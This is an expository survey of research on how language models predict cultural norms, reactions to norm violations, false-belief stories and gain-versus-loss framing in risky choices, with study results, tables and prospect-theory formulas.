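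The models predicted differences between societies much better for some behaviours than for others. For GPT-5, the pattern correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The survey also asked why someone might disapprove of an act. The more often people answered that it was vulgar, rather than inconsiderate or senseless, the better the models predicted which societies disapproved. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. This would be another case of reporting bias, the mismatch between what happens and what people write about. For example, travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public, but few writers mention local attitudes to talking in a library.

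English prompts may hide knowledge that the models have in other languages, so the researchers also prompted them in the language of the local survey for 16 societies. The estimates spread out more, which removed 22 to 69 percent of the shortfall, and the pattern correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12. Some of the extra spread seems to come from the change of language itself rather than from knowledge of the society. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the measured differences between them in either English or Arabic.

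The models were also poor at predicting how norms change over time. The researchers asked them to estimate present-day norms and those from twenty years earlier, then compared the difference with the change between two real surveys covering 26 societies and 120 acts. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65 percent of the acts, and the other models did so for 46 to 52 percent. Always guessing that norms had loosened would have been right for 56 percent.

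One weakness of the survey is that students made up an average of 70 percent of each society's participants. This probably doesn't explain the poor results, because the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely changed how well it did.

### What happens after someone breaks a norm

People also learn to predict who will object when someone breaks a norm, how strongly they will object, and who will let it pass. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, call this second-order social reasoning. It involves beliefs about what other people believe, which psychologists test more directly with false-belief stories. The researchers took 450 violations from Reddit posts, such as wearing a friend's underwear, and asked 871 Americans how observers would and should react. The observers could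 be close (family and good friends), more distant (co-workers and acquaintances) or strangers.

People expected reactions to depend strongly on how close the two people were. "Do nothing" made up 22 percent of expected reactions for family and close friends, 38 percent for acquaintances and 60 percent for strangers. Verbal or physical confrontation fell from 35 percent for family and close friends to 12.5 percent for acquaintances and 8 percent for strangers. This makes sense if the right to object to someone's behaviour depends on having a relationship with them.

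Six post-trained models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted harsher reactions than people did, with too much gossip and confrontation, although several did shift toward inaction for strangers. When asked what observers should do instead of what they would do, the models moved from gossip to open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The models also missed some of the sympathy in people's answers. Shame and guilt made up about 19 percent of the emotions people expected in those close to the offender, but only 4 to 11 percent of those the models predicted.

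Rai and colleagues then reduced the task to the yes-or-no question of whether an observer would punish the act in any way, including by gossiping or staying away. They scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted punishments that were correct with the share of actual punishments that the model predicted. The average score dropped sharply with social distance, to 0.48 for strangers. It was also lower for what observers should do than for what they would do, at least for friends and acquaintances.

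Part of the drop may come from how F1 is calculated, since it tends to be lower when the outcome is rarer. A program that always predicted punishment would score 0.88 if observers punished 78 percent of the time, but 0.57 if they punished 40 percent of the time. The excess of gossip and confrontation in the models' answers is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on F1. Neither the survey answers nor the models' answers record what anyone actually did. People tend to overestimate how strictly others enforce norms, so the models may be further from real behaviour than from the survey.

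The harshness could come from pretraining, since people write more about outrage than about letting things go. It could also come from post-training that rewards firm moral answers. The study included no base models, so it cannot separate the two.

Giving advice on real problems takes the same kind of judgment, but without a rating scale. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen et al., 2026) gave several models 3,023 dilemmas as ordinary requests for advice. Listeners had sent these dilemmas to a Danish radio programme, where a panel of guests discusses what to do. The agreement score combined how often a model and the panel proposed the same action with how often they took the same side on an action both mentioned. On this measure, two identical lists of advice would score about 0.75. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.57. Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters,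 scored highest, while GPT-5 scored 0.52. Some of the disagreement is about style, because the larger models often gave long, detailed lists where the panel had been brief and general. Language models also extracted and matched the advice, which adds error at each step. Gemma 3, which did the matching, was also one of the models tested.

### Whether social knowledge requires a body

According to theories of embodied cognition, people understand concepts through perceiving, moving and interacting with the world. In the strong version, nobody could understand the norms of a crowded elevator without having stood in one. In a moderate version, people can also learn norms from language that describes such experiences. Strimling and colleagues see their results as a challenge to the strong version, because models without bodies predicted American norms so accurately.

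They attribute this accuracy to statistical learning from language alone, but their evidence doesn't isolate the effect of language. All the models they tested had gone through post-training, in which human ratings of answers can act as a kind of social feedback, and several had also learned from images. Base models, which have had no post-training, provide better evidence about learning from text. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 base and post-trained models. They recorded the networks' internal activity while the models read short scenarios about one moral concern, such as care or fairness, and subtracted the average activity for other scenarios. This gave a direction inside the network that represents that concern. They then fed in Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, without showing the models the labels,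 and measured how far each post lay along each direction. The models separated the concerns much as the human labels did. This structure was already present in the base models, and post-training changed parts of it. The study tested broad moral concerns rather than everyday manners, and an orderly internal structure does not guarantee accurate ratings, but the finding makes it likely that much social knowledge comes from predicting text.

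A weaker version of the claim could still be true. People with bodies wrote the training text, so the models may depend on bodily experience indirectly. But the American study rules out the idea that each learner needs its own bodily experience to predict how people will judge ordinary acts.

Defenders of embodiment could point to the models' shared errors, and Strimling and colleagues suggest that complete social understanding may require experience as well as text. Judging short written phrases is also a fairly easy test. *Where Norms and References Collide* introduces a test closer to a robot's work, in which a model must use the norms of cleaning, tidying or serving to work out which object a person means.

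But the pattern of errors across societies fits this explanation badly. If the models failed because they had no bodies, they should have the most trouble with the most physical behaviours. GPT-5 told societies apart best on kissing, which is about as physical as anything in the survey, and worst on talking and reading the newspaper. Differences in what people write down explain that order better than differences in what takes a body to learn.

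## Other people's beliefs: false-belief stories

Predicting what a particular person will do often requires knowing what that person has seen, unlike predicting how most Americans judge an act. For example, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work. When John comes home to play with the cat, he will look in the basket.

To get this right, a reader has to keep track of both where the cat is and where John believes it is. John's belief changes only when he learns something new. A reader who tracks only where the cat is will say that John looks in the box. Psychologists call this a false-belief task, and children usually start to pass it at about age four. In another common version, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and Sam reads the label without looking inside. The wider ability to work out what others believe,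 want and intend is called theory of mind.

### Kosinski's tests and Ullman's alterations

Michal Kosinski of Stanford University gave 40 such stories to successive GPT models. An assistant wrote the stories for the study because the classic ones were probably in the models' training data. The model had to continue a sentence such as "John will look for the cat in the". Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) that an early version of GPT-3 solved about 40 percent of the tasks, a January 2022 version solved 70 percent, and the November 2022 version, davinci-003, solved 90 percent. He suggested that the ability may be a by-product of learning language.

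Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made eight small changes to two of the stories. After each change, the character in the question should no longer hold the false belief, but the model, which Ullman calls GPT-3.5, still gave the old answer every time.

| Story | Change | Wrong answer | Probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popcorn bag | The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95 |
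| Popcorn bag | Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98 |
| Popcorn bag | A friend Sam trusts has told her it holds popcorn | Chocolate | 97 |
| Popcorn bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87 |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | First container | 94 |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers instead of in them | First container | 97 |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | First container | 97 |
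| Cat | The question is where Mark thinks the cat is | First container | 99 |

The last error is the most striking, because Mark moved the cat himself. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. With the transparent bag, the model completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", but it gave "popcorn" a higher probability as the ending of a sentence about what Sam was delighted to have found.

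Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a program answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the answers instead of learning to multiply. Kosinski objected that Ullman had used only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model might fail on the transparent bag because it understands transparency poorly. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen tested this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) by changing the transparent-bag story a little at a time. Their results suggest that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This gap in practical knowledge cannot explain the errors about the phone call or the label that Sam wrote.

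Kosinski then made the test much stricter. In the revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), each task also includes three control stories in which the character's belief is true, for example because Sam looks inside the bag. The task then repeats all four stories with popcorn and chocolate swapped. Each story comes with one question about the facts and one about the belief, and a model solves the task only if it answers all 16 questions correctly.

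Rewriting the original stories to remove unintended cues cut davinci-003's score from 90 to 60 percent, and adding the controls cut it to 20. GPT-4's score fell only from 95 to 75 percent. So davinci-003 had often given the expected answer without tracking what the character knew, while GPT-4 mostly adjusted its answer to each version. Kosinski compares GPT-4's score with six-year-olds' scores, although the children in earlier studies took less strict tests. Both models were post-trained, so the scores are weak evidence about text prediction alone.

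### How people and newer models handle the alterations

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave five tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and a large sample of people. Both the people and the models made almost no errors on ordinary false-belief stories, even when the stories were new. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining why characters in a story say odd things.

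GPT-4 did worse than people only on faux pas. In one story, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible just after Jill has bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't say. The researchers then asked whether it was more likely that she knew or that she didn't, and GPT-4 answered every such question correctly, so its low score had come from not giving a definite answer. Llama 2 outscored people on the original question, but the follow-up test suggested that it was inclined to say that characters didn't know things, whatever the story.

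Strachan and colleagues also gave 757 people altered stories like Ullman's. The GPT models did poorly on these, as before, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Ullman had assumed that anyone with a theory of mind would find the changes trivial. Nobody concludes from these results that people lack a theory of mind, so a model's failure on a single altered story is weaker evidence that the model lacks one than it seemed.

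Reasoning models have since overcome most of the original failures. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories for seven of Ullman's eight changes and marked both the answers and the explanations. On five of the seven, Claude got full marks with its reasoning stage on and 70 percent with it off. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini also got most of these right.

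The two remaining changes, both to the story about a moved object, made the containers transparent or replaced "in" with "on". Claude scored zero on both, with or without reasoning, and so did DeepSeek-R1 and Grok. GPT-5 got half marks for the transparent containers and zero for the other change. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. The flower is in plain view when Adu returns, but Claude called the story a classic false-belief task in its reasoning and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

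De Haan and colleagues think that such stories are hard because the reader must picture the scene. A simpler account fits Claude's explanation at least as well, namely that a character leaving and coming back triggers the familiar answer. The study had only one new story for each change. It also had no human participants, so we don't know how many people would also have said the chest.

### Stating a belief and applying it

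In real life, people seldom ask where John thinks the cat is. They use their idea of what he believes to predict what he will do, or to decide whether he acted sensibly. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested these skills separately. Language models wrote 3,600 two-sentence stories, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

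1. **Awareness:** is Mary likely to know about the mould?
2. **Behaviour:** will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
3. **Judgment:** Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

The answers all follow from the fact that Mary can't see into the can. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 21 models. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are conversational models, and the other four are reasoning models.

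| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

A judgment score of 15 percent is far below chance, so GPT-4o was repeatedly making the same mistake. It apparently judged Mary by the facts in the story instead of by what she knew. The question is slightly ambiguous, since buying mouldy chips is in one sense always a bad idea, but Gu and colleagues report that people answered the three questions more consistently than the models did.

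GPT-4o made the same mistake on the behaviour question in a story about a snake. Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox that has a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When told to think step by step, it gave the same answer. Its reasoning carefully covered the danger of the snake but not how the neighbour could have known about it.

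Much of the problem is that models don't use the character's belief unless reminded of it. When the researchers put the awareness question and the model's own answer back into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores rose to 96.9 percent on behaviour and 84.1 percent on judgment. The reminder helped GPT-4o less, whose judgment score reached only 42.2 percent.

Older models show the same gap on a different set of stories. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 identified a character's false belief 69 percent of the time but predicted the resulting action only 19 percent of the time. For GPT-4, the figures were 98 and 81 percent. In *EnactToM* (2026), a test for AI agents, several models also scored much higher on questions about beliefs than on tasks that depended on those beliefs.

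Models look better in games, perhaps because the rules make it obvious that the opponent's thinking matters. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and models played a version of rock-paper-scissors against a program that sometimes reasoned about what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 adapted to how deeply the program was reasoning and did better than the people. But the people had three seconds per move, while the model had no such limit and could read the record of earlier rounds in its prompt.

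In another game, an employee gains by correctly guessing whether the employer will inspect. GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points when it just chose a move and 27.8 when the prompt made it predict the employer's move first. As with the SimpleToM reminder, stating the other side's view made the model more likely to use it.

### Do models represent beliefs or match story patterns?

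These results have two possible explanations. A model may keep track of what each character believes and use that when the text requires it, or it may match the story to the many it has read in which someone leaves a room and an object moves, and supply the usual ending. Ullman's results favour pattern matching for GPT-3.5, and the remaining failures on transparent containers suggest that some of it persists. Pattern matching does not easily explain GPT-4's success on most of Kosinski's controls, because the usual ending would be wrong in those stories. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* that researchers should still rule out other simple explanations, such as learned associations, as they do with animals.

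Some base models also respond to what characters know. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models, many of them base models, by comparing the probabilities they gave the two locations at the end of a story. Half of the 192 passages described a true belief, so always choosing the original location would score 50 percent. The models averaged 56.4 percent. The base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 13B shared the best score, 74.5 percent, while people scored 82.7 percent. Larger models did better, but post-training made no significant difference. Text prediction therefore teaches some sensitivity to what characters know, though these fairly small models had less of it than people.

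Ullman warned that even a model that passed every altered story might not have a theory of mind, because that depends on how it reaches its answers. Several teams have since examined the networks' internal activity. Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of Mistral 7B, a post-trained model, and could identify both what was true in a story and what the character believed. Changing that activity in a chosen direction raised the model's accuracy on false beliefs from 33 to 66 percent but lowered its accuracy on true ones from 95 to 85 percent.

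Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found a more specific mechanism in base models with seven billion parameters. Given that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, these models can complete a sentence about Anna's belief with "blue" and one about the facts with "red". The researchers copied small parts of the network's activity from one story into another at the moment of answering, and found two parts with different jobs:

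- One part holds the colour. Copying it from a story about another colour changes the answer to that colour, whether the question concerns Anna's belief or the facts.
- Another part selects between belief and fact. Copying it switches the answer from the colour Anna believes in to the real one, or back, without bringing in a colour from the other story.

A model that had only memorized how such stories end would not need a separate switch of this kind. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found a similarly systematic process in Llama 3 70B, a post-trained model. To say which drink a character believes is in a container, the model first works out that drink's position in the story, then goes back to that position to fetch the word. In one test, the answer to the original story was "coffee" and the answer to a second story was "tea". Copying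 only the position from the second story made the model say "beer", the drink at that position in the original story.

This is good evidence that some models represent beliefs, at least in short and regular stories, but it doesn't show that they use those representations whenever they should. Steele and colleagues tested only a character's belief about colour, not what the character would do as a result, and SimpleToM shows that a model can identify a belief correctly but still predict the wrong action. A model may well keep track of beliefs and still give a familiar ending when a story resembles one it has often seen.

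The base models in Steele's study also had an easier task than those in Trott's. Steele's stories state what a character believes or whom the character saw, while Trott's leave the reader to infer the character's belief from who was in the room. That may be why seven-billion-parameter models handled Steele's stories reliably, while the best model in Trott's study, with 13 billion parameters, still got a quarter of the passages wrong.

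## Risky choices worded as gains or as losses

A model that predicts people well also has to predict their inconsistencies, and the best-known inconsistency in choices about risk comes from wording. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine an outbreak likely to kill 600 people. One group chose between two programs:

- Program A saves 200 people.
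- Program B has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody.

Another group read the same story, but with the outcomes worded as deaths:

- Under Program C, 400 people die.
- Under Program D, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die.

Saving 200 of the 600 leaves 400 to die, so programs A and C are the same, as are B and D. Both gambles save 200 people on average. In the first group 72 percent chose the sure program, but in the second only 22 percent did. This is a framing effect, a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes in different words. It violates invariance, the condition that wording should not affect a choice.

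### How prospect theory explains the reversal

Kahneman and Tversky had already proposed an explanation, prospect theory, in 1979. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and the wording can move that point. "200 people will be saved" may lead readers to compare the outcome with everyone dying and count each survivor as a gain, while "400 people will die" may lead them to compare it with everyone living and count each death as a loss.

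People also become less sensitive as the numbers grow. The first 200 deaths feel worse than a further 200 on top of 400. A common formula for the value of a gain or a loss of size $x$, which Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) use in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, is

$$v(\text{gain}) = x^{\sigma}, \qquad v(\text{loss}) = -\lambda x^{\sigma}$$

When $\sigma$ is below 1, large amounts count for less than their size suggests. When $\lambda$ is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which psychologists call loss aversion. To see how the reversal arises, take $\sigma = 0.5$ (a square root) and $\lambda = 2$:

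- **Gain wording.** Saving 200 people is worth $\sqrt{200}$, or 14.1. Saving 600 is worth 24.5, and a one-in-three chance of that is worth 8.2. The sure program is better.
- **Loss wording.** Losing 400 people is worth $-2\sqrt{400}$, or −40. Losing 600 is worth −49, and a two-in-three chance of that is worth −32.7. The gamble is less bad.

Loss aversion does not explain the reversal, although it is often given as the reason. It multiplies both loss values by the same number, $\lambda$, so the gamble would be preferred whatever $\lambda$ was. Loss aversion matters when a single gamble mixes gains and losses, such as a coin toss to win or lose $100.

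The theory's last part is probability weighting. People tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The usual formula is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma})^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.79$, a value that Ge and colleagues fitted to their human participants, a 10 percent chance counts as about 15 percent, one in three as 35 percent and two in three as 61 percent. In the disease problem, this makes the gamble a little more attractive in both versions, which strengthens the preference for Program D and slightly weakens the preference for Program A.

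### Whether "200" means "at least 200"

Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, objects that readers may not take the two versions to mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, while the gamble accounts for all 600. Readers may also take the numbers as minimums, just as someone who says she has $20 for a taxi may well have more. On that reading, Program A saves 200 people or more and Program C saves 200 or fewer, so it is sensible to choose A in one version and reject C in the other.

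Mandel tested this with a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region, and asked people how they read the numbers. Of those who answered, 64 percent had taken them to mean "at least", 30 percent "exactly" and 6 percent "at most". Only the people who had read "at least" showed a framing effect. Mandel then described the sure plan in full, saying that it would save 200 people and not save 400. The share reading "at least" fell to 24 percent, and the wording no longer affected people's choices.

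In another experiment, Mandel put the word "exactly" before the numbers. The gap between the two wordings in the share of people choosing the sure option shrank from 32 points to 16, but with only about 38 people per version, the reduction was not statistically significant. In *Exactly* (2013), Simmons and Nelson repeated this experiment with about 98 people per version and still found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn runs a version with "exactly" in class every year. Over two years, 63 percent of 250 students chose to save 200 people for sure, but 25 percent chose to let 400 die for sure.

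The "at least" reading therefore can't be the whole explanation. Filling in the missing half may also work because the reader then sees the same outcome as both a gain and a loss.

### Six models on the same kind of choice

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models four scenarios with the same numbers as the disease problem: an outbreak threatens 600 people, a reserve fund may lose $600,000, a storm threatens 600 pieces of municipal equipment, and a wildfire threatens 600 hectares of forest. The safe option always saves a third of the total. The gamble saves everything or nothing, and the chance of saving everything is one in three in two scenarios and between 10 and 50 percent in the other two.

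In the original set, the outbreak and fund scenarios were worded as gains, and the storm and wildfire scenarios as losses. A difference between the wordings could have come from the topics, since a model may choose the safe option more often when lives are at stake than when trees are. The researchers therefore added a mirrored version of each scenario, so that every topic appeared in both wordings. They also randomised whether the safe option was A or B, which averages out position bias.

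All six models dated from 2024 and 2025 and answered without a reasoning stage. They made 11,519 choices, including some on paraphrased versions, which the table leaves out. In part of the experiment, a model could first read cards with more information about the options. The second and third columns give the percentage of safe choices when no cards were available, and the others give the gap between the two wordings in percentage points.

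| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 38 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 59 | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 | 28 | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 70 | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 | 5 | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 23 | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

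Without cards, every model shifted in the same direction as people do, by 27 to 79 points, compared with 50 for the students of 1981. GPT-4.1 never took the gamble under gain wording but usually took it under loss wording, so its choices under either wording alone don't show a settled attitude to risk. When the researchers paraphrased the scenarios but kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording the same, the no-card gap varied by 7 points for the steadiest model and by 50 for the least steady.

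Mandel's objection applies to these results too. As in the original problem, the safe option mentioned only what would be kept or only what would be lost, so a model that treated the numbers as minimums would produce the same pattern. Chandramouli and Gernand did not ask the models how they read the numbers.

### Reading more before choosing

A person facing a real decision can usually find out more before choosing, and the cards were meant to imitate this. The model saw the names of seven cards, such as "Cost", "Timing" and "Worst case", and could pick at most two, three or four of them. It then read those cards and made its choice.

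In every model, the gap was smaller with two cards than with none, and for Qwen3 it almost disappeared. Adding more cards did not always shrink the gap further. It grew again for Qwen3, and for GPT-4o-mini it was larger with four cards than with none. The researchers had decided to count a gap as negligible only if its whole margin of error lay within 10 points of zero. Two of the 18 combinations of model and card limit met this standard.

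It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the information itself. Without cards, the model answered a single question, but with cards it first made a selection and then answered, and this change of format may have affected its choices. The format was the same with two cards and four. Going from two to four shrank the gap by 7 to 13 points in four models but widened it by 8 and 30 points in the other two, a much weaker result than the drop from no cards to two.

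The cards also favoured the safe option. Only the "Benefits" card gave the gamble an advantage, while most of the others added delays, side effects or consequences of failure. At the higher card limits, models opened "Worst case" in at least 90 percent of runs. Under loss wording, a model that leaned toward the gamble therefore read mainly reasons to avoid it. This would close the gap between choices under gain and loss wording even if the model remained just as sensitive to wording. Some cards also restated the outcomes in the opposite wording, which may have had the same effect as Mandel's filled-in version.

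For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from one scenario, the outbreak in which 400 people die. With cards available, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option there in 73 percent of runs and GPT-4o in 66 percent, compared with at least 96.7 percent in every other scenario. This scenario is closest to the famous original, so the models may have been repeating a pattern from the many textbooks that discuss the original. They may also react more strongly to deaths than to lost money or burnt forest. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

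The researchers also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students at Penn State University. When students had opened no cards or one, they made the safe choice 69 percent of the time under gain wording and 49 percent under loss wording. When they had opened more cards, there was no clear difference.

This looks like the models' pattern, but the students' scenarios had no mirrored versions and the two gain-worded ones always came first, so topic and order changed along with the wording. The students also chose how many cards to open, and they opened fewer in the later scenarios, perhaps because they were tired. The results therefore don't show that information reduces framing effects in people, and the 19-point difference isn't comparable with the models' gaps.

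### Asking for advice

People who consult a model often describe one risky plan and ask whether to go ahead. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 such scenarios about health, money, education and careers, and legal disputes. In one, a person with $20,000 in savings is thinking of putting $8,000 into a friend's startup. The gain version mentions a 60 percent chance that the investment will turn out well, and the loss version mentions a 40 percent chance that it will not. The researchers varied the chance of success from 20 to 80 percent and asked seven models to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

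The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4 percent of 6,644 comparisons. It flipped between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 percent, or 42 cases. All other changes were to or from "uncertain". The most common was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording (1,301 cases), followed by "yes" to "uncertain" (681 cases).

Loss wording made the models more cautious about the startup, whereas in the disease problem it made them gamble. These results are compatible because the disease problem offers a sure loss that only the gamble can avoid, while the person with the startup can keep the money. Describing the plan by its chance of failure makes it look worse, much as meat looks worse labeled "25 percent fat" than "75 percent lean". Psychologists call this attribute framing. It also violates invariance, but we can learn little from it about the reversal that prospect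 theory was meant to explain.

A good adviser also might not ignore the difference in wording. Someone who writes about a 40 percent chance of failure, rather than a 60 percent chance of success, may be hinting at doubts, and picking up such hints about the writer would help a model predict text. Zhang and colleagues themselves point out that consistent advice can still be bad.

To check that the changes were not just random variation, the researchers repeated some prompts three times with three of the models, using more conversational wording. Recommendations differed 7.1 percent of the time between repeats of the same prompt and 34.3 percent of the time between the gain and loss versions.

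They then tried two remedies on these conversational prompts. The first rewrote the probability in a standard form that states the chances of both outcomes, such as a 60 percent chance of success and a 40 percent chance of no success. This cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2 to 6.7 percent. The second left the wording alone and told the model to work out both probabilities and disregard the user's phrasing, but the rate was still 22.8 percent.

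The standard form succeeds because the rewriting turns the gain version and the loss version into the same text. Any remaining differences are random variation, which is why 6.7 percent is so close to the 7.1 percent for repeated prompts. The rewriting does not make the model less sensitive to wording, but it is still useful to developers who build products around a model and can rewrite the user's question first. The weaker result for the instruction shows that the models did not reliably make the conversion themselves.

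### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge and colleagues asked whether training a model to reason changes how it handles risk. They gave three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people in the United States.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
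| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

The researchers also worded each pair as losses, so the second pair became a choice between an 80 percent chance of losing $5,000 and a certain loss of $3,500. They varied the order of the options and whether they asked for an explanation. They then compared every model's choices with the people's and with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher average payoff.

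The models fell into two groups. One contained the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other contained the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The correlation between two models' choices was above 0.8 within each group, but typically 0.6 or lower across groups. The reasoning models' choices correlated with the payoff maximiser's at 0.86 to 1, and the conversational models' choices at below 0.5. The order of the options strongly influenced the conversational models but hardly affected the reasoning models.

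Neither group's choices closely resembled people's. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched people best, with a correlation of only 0.42. People's choices were almost unrelated to the payoff maximiser's, with a correlation of 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people are known not to maximise payoff. The conversational models were somewhat closer to people than the reasoning models were, but their inconsistencies were mostly different from people's.

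### What frame consistency measures

Ge and colleagues report that gain and loss wording affected people considerably less than it affected conversational models, and that people were closer to reasoning models in this respect. Their measure, frame consistency, compares how often a chooser picks option A when the pair describes gains with how often it picks A when the pair describes losses:

$$1 - \left|\,P(A \mid \text{gain}) - \bigl(1 - P(A \mid \text{loss})\bigr)\right|$$

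They average this over the pairs. A payoff maximiser scores 1, because it chooses the option with the higher average amount when the amounts are gains and the other option when they are losses.

The measure checks whether a chooser's preference flips when gains become losses. This isn't quite the effect that Tversky and Kahneman found with two descriptions of one outcome, because winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are different outcomes. In the second pair, a person who follows prospect theory, the textbook human pattern, takes the certain gain (option B) but gambles (option A) to avoid the certain loss, which gives a perfect score of 1. Someone who dislikes risk equally in both cases picks B twice and scores 0, despite having a steady attitude to risk.

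The human score also describes the participants as a group. If half of them choose A in each version, the group scores 1, even if every person answered at random. People's choices were more evenly divided than the models', which makes a high score easier to reach. The comparison shows that conversational models' choices over gains and losses mirrored each other less closely than people's did, but not that people would be less swayed than these models by the wording of the disease problem.

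The match with the payoff maximiser is better evidence that reasoning models depart from the human pattern. In the second pair, the payoff maximiser gambles for the gain and accepts the certain loss, while prospect theory usually predicts the opposite choice in both versions. But one option in each of Ge's pairs has a higher average payoff, so a model can find an answer by doing the arithmetic. Arithmetic can't settle the choice in the disease problem, where the averages are equal, or in Zhang's scenarios, which give no values for success or failure.

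Reasoning seems to reduce the effect of wording much less in those cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models Ge tested, changed its advice in 32.6 percent of Zhang's comparisons, and GPT-5 did so in 33.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed theirs in about 23 percent, and the small conversational model GPT-4o-mini in 63 percent. A reasoning stage seems to remove the effect of wording when calculation settles the choice, but it may not otherwise.

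### Stated odds and past results

People also choose differently when they learn the odds from experience instead of reading them. To test something similar, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from the same gamble. For example, a 70 percent chance of $100 might become a list with fifteen payoffs of $100 and five of nothing.

With these histories, all the leading models moved away from the payoff maximiser's choices and toward the human choices. The shift was large for the conversational models and moderate for the reasoning models, although smaller open reasoning models also shifted a great deal. People instead came closer to maximising payoff when they saw histories.

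Some difference between choices made from stated odds and from a list of past results would be reasonable, since 20 results give only a rough idea of the odds. Many models did choose more like the payoff maximiser with 100 results than with 20. But a model with steady preferences shouldn't change its attitude to a gamble much just because the odds are shown as a list, and the conversational models changed theirs more than the uncertainty seems to justify.

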